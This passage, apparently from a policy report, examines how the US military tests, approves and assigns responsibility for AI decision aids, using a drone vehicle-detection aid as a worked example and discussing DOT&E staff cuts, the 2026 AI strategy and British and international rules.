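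Supporters of bounded roles would limit the job instead of trying to describe every input. The brigade's language model could answer questions with access only to maintenance reports and no memory of earlier questions. Software would reject any answer that did not point to a line in a report. Testers could then sample real questions and measure an error rate, as they did in the example with 300 questions. As with the randomly drawn flights, the estimate holds only while future questions resemble the sample.

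A programme can then widen the role in stages. The brigade might next let an agent draft supply plans in the background while staff continue to write their own. If the drafts are good enough, planners could use them in an exercise, with the agent's memory cleared each evening. Later the agent could keep its memory for a week. Since each stage changes one thing, testers can trace a drop in performance to its likely cause. But passing one stage is weak evidence about the next, so each needs its own test. Results for an agent that keeps its memory should also expire sooner.

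Richard and colleagues object that these limits would remove the reason for using an agent in one case, a system that maintains a picture of a naval operation as one watch of officers replaces another. Freezing its memory would preserve the version that testers examined, but the officers would lose the continuity they wanted. The programme has to choose between a useful feature and stronger evidence, and testers can at least show the feature's drawbacks by running the agent with and without it.

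A more serious objection is that limits on tools work less well for decision aids than for systems that act by themselves. Software can block a system's action, but a planning aid does harm when a person believes its bad advice. An agent that can read only approved sources and write only to one screen can still recommend sending fuel trucks over a destroyed bridge. Software can catch that error if someone thought to write the rule, but a mistaken reading of the enemy's intentions would pass every automatic check.

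Testers therefore have a good case for claiming a meaningful operating range when the job is narrow and staff can check the answers against a source, but a weak one when the tool gives open-ended advice on what a commander should do. For the maintenance questions, the limits can be enforced and wrong answers are easy to expose. For the port campaign, testers can support claims about dates, sources and the variation between plans, but the commander still relies on staff with the time and knowledge to reject a plausible but bad plan.

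## Deciding to field the system and who answers for it

After the tests, an official has to decide whether the brigade may use the vehicle aid, for what purposes and until when. That official probably did not attend the trials and has other programmes to consider, so the decision depends heavily on how the testers write up their results.

### What the test report must contain

US federal law requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress before a major programme goes beyond a first small production run. The report must state whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The law still allows the department to buy a system if the report is unfavourable. A small software aid usually falls outside this law unless the Director's office has chosen to oversee it.

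A verdict of "effective" is too coarse for a learned system, which may work well over open ground at noon and badly in haze. The test report should set out which uses the evidence supports, which conditions the aid failed in, which conditions nobody tested, and what risk remains if the brigade follows every rule. Failed and untested conditions need separate entries because they lead to different decisions. If the aid failed in thick haze, the brigade should not use it there until the developer has improved it, but if nobody tested it at dawn, a few more flights might be enough to settle whether it works then.

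Testers should express the remaining risk in terms of the decision. "A recall of 92%" means little to an official who has never worked with detection software, whereas "about 12 wrong reports a day" is easy to weigh. A finding for version 2 of the aid might read:

- *Supported use:* choosing where a drone looks next, in daylight without snow, with visibility above 5 kilometres and from heights of 500 to 3,500 metres.
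- *Requirements not met:* the flights support a recall of at least 87%, not the required 90%. In three-hour shifts, 12 of the analysts' 98 reports were wrong, which is more than one in ten.
- *Failed conditions:* thick haze, farmland with snow, and vehicles beside buildings, of which the aid marked 13 of 25.
- *Untested conditions:* night, vehicles under nets and enemy decoys. Tests over other snowy ground were too small to support a claim.
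- *Remaining risk:* on a day with 100 military vehicles in view, the commander will not hear about roughly 14 of them and will receive about 12 wrong reports. If the enemy parks beside buildings, the aid may miss half.
- *Use not supported:* aiming weapons.

The aid has missed two requirements, but refusing it would leave the brigade with an analyst who finds about 25 of the 100 vehicles by eye. The official can therefore permit the supported use and attach conditions. The analysts made most of their mistakes in the third hour, so one condition could be that a fresh analyst takes over after two hours. If the fresh analyst does as well as the others did in their first hour, wrong reports should fall from 12 of 98 to about 7 of 93, which would meet the requirement for wrong reports. Nobody has tested this arrangement, so the official should ask for a trial within a month.

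Other conditions might limit the aid to one brigade, require the analyst to search a random sample of images by eye, or end the permission when the test results expire. A condition is useful only if somebody can tell when a unit breaks it. "Use with appropriate caution" is too vague for that, but somebody could check a rule that no report from the aid goes to the artillery until another source has identified the target, provided that each report is marked as coming from the aid.

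### Who may accept the remaining risk

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks each hazard by its severity and probability. The service's most senior acquisition official decides whether to accept a high risk, a programme executive officer decides on a serious one, and the programme manager decides on a medium or low one. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. In November 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace programme executive officers, Military Times reports.

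Under this scheme, who has to sign off on the risk depends on how the aid is used, even if its error rate stays the same. A wrong report that sends a drone to look at a haystack wastes a flight, and the programme manager can accept that risk even if it happens every day. If the same report aims artillery, it may kill somebody, which the standard puts in its worst category of severity. At 12 wrong reports a day, the risk would be high, and only the service's top acquisition official could accept it.

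The standard deals with unintended death, injury and damage, and engineers mostly apply it to hazards such as fires and crashes. A programme should decide explicitly to include the harm a unit might do to civilians because of a wrong report. Otherwise the safety documents could be complete and still leave out the aid's most serious hazard.

### What each person could know and control

A fair division of responsibility depends on what each person could have known and changed at the time. The records of where the data came from help establish what they could have known. The table applies this idea to the vehicle aid.

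| Person | Could know | Could control | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the settings and the faults of earlier versions | The design and the honesty of the documents | A known fault left out of the data card |
| Programme manager | The contract, the schedule and which tests the budget leaves out | Testers' access, time and money | A test dropped to meet a delivery date |
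| Tester | The measured results and the gaps in them | The choice of conditions and the wording of the finding | A claim that goes beyond the evidence |
| Approving official | Everything in the report, and the intended use | Permission, conditions and expiry date | Accepting a risk unread, or one above the official's authority |
| Commander | The mission, the day's weather and the aid's limits | When to use the aid, the pace of work and further checks before an attack | Use outside the limits, or a pace that makes review worthless |
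| Operator | The original image and local circumstances | Confirming, rejecting, and reporting doubts | Carelessness, judged by the time available |

Suppose two of the brigade's three analysts fall ill in August. The commander gives the third all 1,080 of the day's alerts, which leaves 10 seconds for each, and sends the confirmed reports straight to the artillery. The analyst confirms a farm lorry as a target, and the shelling kills its driver. The analyst made the mistake, but in the trial with planted errors, analysts working at that speed missed 30% of them. The commander bears most of the responsibility for setting the pace and ignoring the ban on using the system to aim weapons. If the result about pace had stayed in the testers' files, the commander would still have broken the ban but could not have known about the result, and the people who wrote and approved the instructions would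 have to explain why they left it out.

The table works badly when one person knows about a problem and another controls whether it gets fixed. A tester may know that nobody has tried the aid against decoys but have no money for more flights, and the programme manager who has the money may not understand why decoys matter. The written finding is meant to inform the manager, who can't claim ignorance after reading it.

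Under international law, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whichever individual was at fault. Criminal liability generally requires intent, knowledge or something close to recklessness, so an honest mistake based on a faulty aid will seldom be a crime. The armed forces must therefore hold people accountable mostly through their own investigations, discipline and promotion decisions. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the Defense Department has plenty of principles but often too little clarity about who is responsible for what, according to Military Times.

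### British and international rules

Other rules supplement or differ from the American ones.

| Rule | Force | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US general test instruction and AI manual (2024) | Binding within the department | Operational tests with real users, and a record of how the system conforms to the ethical principles | Acceptable error rates, and specific procedures for generative AI |
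| UK Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | Binding within the Ministry of Defence | Assessment of ethical risks, and named senior officers for responsible AI | Acceptable error rates |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | A political commitment | Well-defined uses, testing over the whole life of a system, and the ability to switch it off | How much testing is enough, and who checks |
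| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | Treaty law for the states that joined | A decision on whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare | Whether a decision aid counts as one |

The British publication *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* starts with accountability, whereas the American manual starts with testing. One of the ministry's five ethical principles is that human responsibility for an AI system must be clearly established, along with how people control it throughout its life. Each main part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, so an outsider can at least find out whom to ask. According to GAO, the American services have designated similar leads, one of the first steps they completed under the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI.

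Naming an officer does not show that the officer can do the job. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the officers' own report, presents governance, risk management, training and accountabilities as still unfinished. The report is the ministry's own account, and Britain has nothing in this field as detailed and public as GAO's audits.

The United States proposed the Political Declaration in February 2023. It calls on states to have senior officials oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", to let their own defence staff audit how developers built a system, and to train users to understand its limits. Neither China nor Russia had endorsed it by October 2024, and it created no body to inspect or compare what states do. Its practical value is mostly domestic, because an officer who wants a proper test can point out that the government has publicly promised one.

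Legal review matters most when an aid supports targeting. Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The United States has not, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. A program that flags places for an analyst to check is hard to describe as a weapon. Once its alerts help to select targets for artillery, lawyers have a good argument that it forms part of a means or method of warfare. The Political Declaration recommends steps such as legal reviews for military AI capabilities in general, so its recommendations apply whether or not the aid counts as a weapon.

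The lawyers need the testers' results because they must decide, among other things, whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military target. When a decision aid is used with artillery, they cannot judge that without knowing how often, and where, the aid's reports are wrong. A retrained model or a new use may call for a new legal review, much as it calls for a new operational test. But a favourable review does not clear any particular attack. Under the Protocol, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander who knows that about one report in eight is wrong, and has a drone free to check the target, would find it difficult to argue that firing without checking met that duty.

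### The operational test office after the cuts

All these rules depend on somebody independent having the time and skill to examine the evidence. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, Military Times reports, and was still 45 in January 2026.

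The cuts fell unevenly across areas, according to GAO's breakdown. The land and expeditionary group, which would probably handle an army brigade's vehicle aid, went from 19 posts to 5 by January, while the cyber group went from 10 to 9. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The breakdown adds up to only 89 posts for May 2025, so it may omit some of the abolished units.

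The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. GAO found that some of the removed programmes had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and the office itself had decided that some no longer needed oversight. The public figures do not divide the 92 lost programmes among these reasons, so nobody outside can tell how many the office would have kept with a full staff. The remaining staff have more to do. The list had about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post in 2024 and now has about 3.8 for each of the 45 posts. This is only a rough indicator, since not every post belongs to an action officer, the official who assesses individual programmes.

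Action officers told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they have fewer secure rooms for examining classified programmes. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The warning about weapons came from staff whose office had just been cut, and GAO identified no fielded system with a fault that the office missed because of the cuts. But such a case would be hard to find, because the staff who left used to look for these faults.

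The rank of the office's staff matters as well as their number. Its deputy directors used to belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top civilian grade, and ranked roughly with a two-star general. More junior action officers now act as deputies. A lower-ranking tester will find it harder to tell a general that a favourite system has failed.

A small AI aid could fall outside the office's oversight altogether. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding. Action officers feared that the services might use this route to avoid operational tests. A service's test organisation can still test such a system, but it belongs to the same service that wants to field it.

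### Unfinished work on responsible AI

The Pentagon's plan for responsible AI has also fallen behind. In its October 2026 audit, GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete as of April. The lines of effort were meant to give programmes the tools, processes and resources to apply the ethical principles throughout a system's life. The division that supports the work had filled three of its ten posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while the AI office was being restructured.

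A count of unfinished efforts is a crude measure, since designating a lead and building a test tool each count as one. The lapse in the Responsible AI Working Council's meetings is easier to interpret. The council, where different parts of the department discuss their problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, Military Times reports. Officials from four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period. The council later resumed meeting but still had no charter stating its duties or how often it should meet.

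The department agreed to write a charter and address the staffing. KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the audit appeared, too soon to count as a refusal. More concerning for fielding decisions, six of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment. A good team should find risks, but someone then has the difficult job of deciding which ones the troops will have to accept.

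### What the January 2026 strategy changes

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is to run a monthly Barrier Removal Board that may waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy does not name any test for the board to waive. Congress has protected operational testing of major programmes by law, but the AI manual's detailed procedures, including the use of a test set withheld from developers, exist only as department policy. The board could therefore waive the rules written specifically for learned systems.

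The under secretary who oversees developmental testing has also overseen the AI office since August 2025. That office is in charge of both speeding up AI adoption and responsible AI. So one official has to accelerate AI, check its development and decide which checks to waive. DOT&E is outside this chain of authority, so its reduced capacity matters more.

The 30-day target is narrower than some accounts suggest. The strategy orders the AI office to arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. A unit could meet the target by having a model ready on day 30 and testing it before use. However, the AI office must also report monthly on deployment speed for the strategy's leading projects, and will rank other AI efforts by speed and impact. The strategy does not require a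 comparable measure of error rates, so a manager who delays a model to test it will look worse in the monthly figures.

The strategy also seeks "any lawful use" terms in contracts for AI services, and models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses. This removes one outside check on how units use a model. War on the Rocks argues that the department is choosing suppliers with fewer restrictions just when it lacks the capacity to verify their products. There is a reasonable case for letting an elected government, not a company, decide how its forces use a tool, but this also leaves the department solely responsible for setting the limits.

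### The dispute over speed and independent testing

Supporters of the changes argue that delay also harms people. Hegseth said he wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that the department should accept more failures in buying weapons so that troops face fewer dangers in battle. His strategy describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers in testing as operational risks. He gave a different reason for the cuts at DOT&E, saying they removed redundant functions that the law did not require, and he expected them to save $300 million a year.

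The argument about delay is sound as far as it goes. While the brigade waits for test results, its analyst finds 25 vehicles a day instead of 86, and a patrol may run into one of the others. The question is how that cost compares with the cost of fielding a faulty aid. Suppose a sound aid saves B lives a month, a faulty one costs H lives a month, the test takes T months and, without it, the fault would go unnoticed for D months. If q is the probability of a serious fault and the test always finds one, testing first saves more lives when

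q·H·D > (1 − q)·B·T.

With invented values of B = 1, T = 2, H = 3 and D = 6, testing first is better if the chance of a serious fault is above 10%. This threshold changes sharply with how the system is used and how long the test takes.

| Case | Test first if the chance of a serious fault exceeds |
|---|---|
| Aid used to aim artillery, two-month test | 10% |
| Same use, but the fault goes unnoticed for 12 months | 5% |
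| Same use, two-week test (half a month) | 3% |
| Aid used only to direct drones (H = 0.1), two-month test | 77% |

A general rule that speed outweighs risk therefore cannot be right for every aid. It is plausible for the drone flights, where the brigade could start immediately and test at the same time. It is much weaker for artillery, especially in units that do not monitor their systems and would take longer to notice a fault. The formula also counts all lives equally and leaves out the law, which does not allow a commander to skip a feasible check of a target on the grounds that skipping it saves time on average.

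Critics add that removing tests may not speed up fielding much. War on the Rocks, which welcomes the removal of many barriers, reports that certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and that the Pentagon also lacks engineers, computing power and usable data. Its figures are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, a test of a few weeks is seldom the main cause of delay. It also argues that operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has established where it fails, and then work around it. The Pentagon's approach to responsible AI was based on a similar idea, that trustworthy systems would be adopted faster.

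In an August letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) recalls that Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests. According to the letter, DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. Warren's office also cites a law for fiscal year 2026 that requires the department to request enough money for DOT&E to do its duties. Senator Elizabeth Warren is a political opponent of Hegseth, but most of the letter's figures come from GAO. The loss of the reports is serious for this dispute because outsiders would look there for evidence that a smaller testing staff is missing more faults.

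### Testing faster without testing less

Some delay comes from how the department organises tests. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations to close gaps it had found in the Pentagon's test policies, including that programmes test with digital twins, software replicas that engineers keep matched to the real system. The department accepted seven in full and five in part, and rejected one. According to Warren's office, the department had carried out none of them as of August 2026.

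CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) proposes shared, validated simulators so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. It also recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, since testers waste time if they discover a hidden model late, and that safety rules for test ranges be revised, because a trial without a crew on board puts fewer lives at risk. These changes would shorten preparation without reducing the evidence needed, but a flaw in a shared simulator can distort results in the same way for every programme that uses it.

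Most of the preparation for the vehicle aid could happen before a new version arrives. The brigade would need a store of labelled images that the developer has never seen, a panel of analysts on call and a written list of limits.

| Days after delivery | Work | Use permitted if the results are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Automatic tests on the withheld images, with separate results for each important group | None |
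| 4 to 17 | The new version runs in the background while analysts use the old one | None |
| 10 to 24 | The panel works full shifts with planted errors | None |
| 25 to 30 | Testers write the finding, and the official decides | Choosing where a drone looks next |
| After 30 | Flights in new conditions and a full operational test | Other uses, each with its own approval |

This schedule meets the 30-day target for the less dangerous use and leaves artillery for later. It saves time by overlapping tasks and keeping staff on standby, so it costs money even in months when no new version arrives. It also needs someone independent to read the finding in the last week, and DOT&E's land group has only five posts for all the programmes it oversees.
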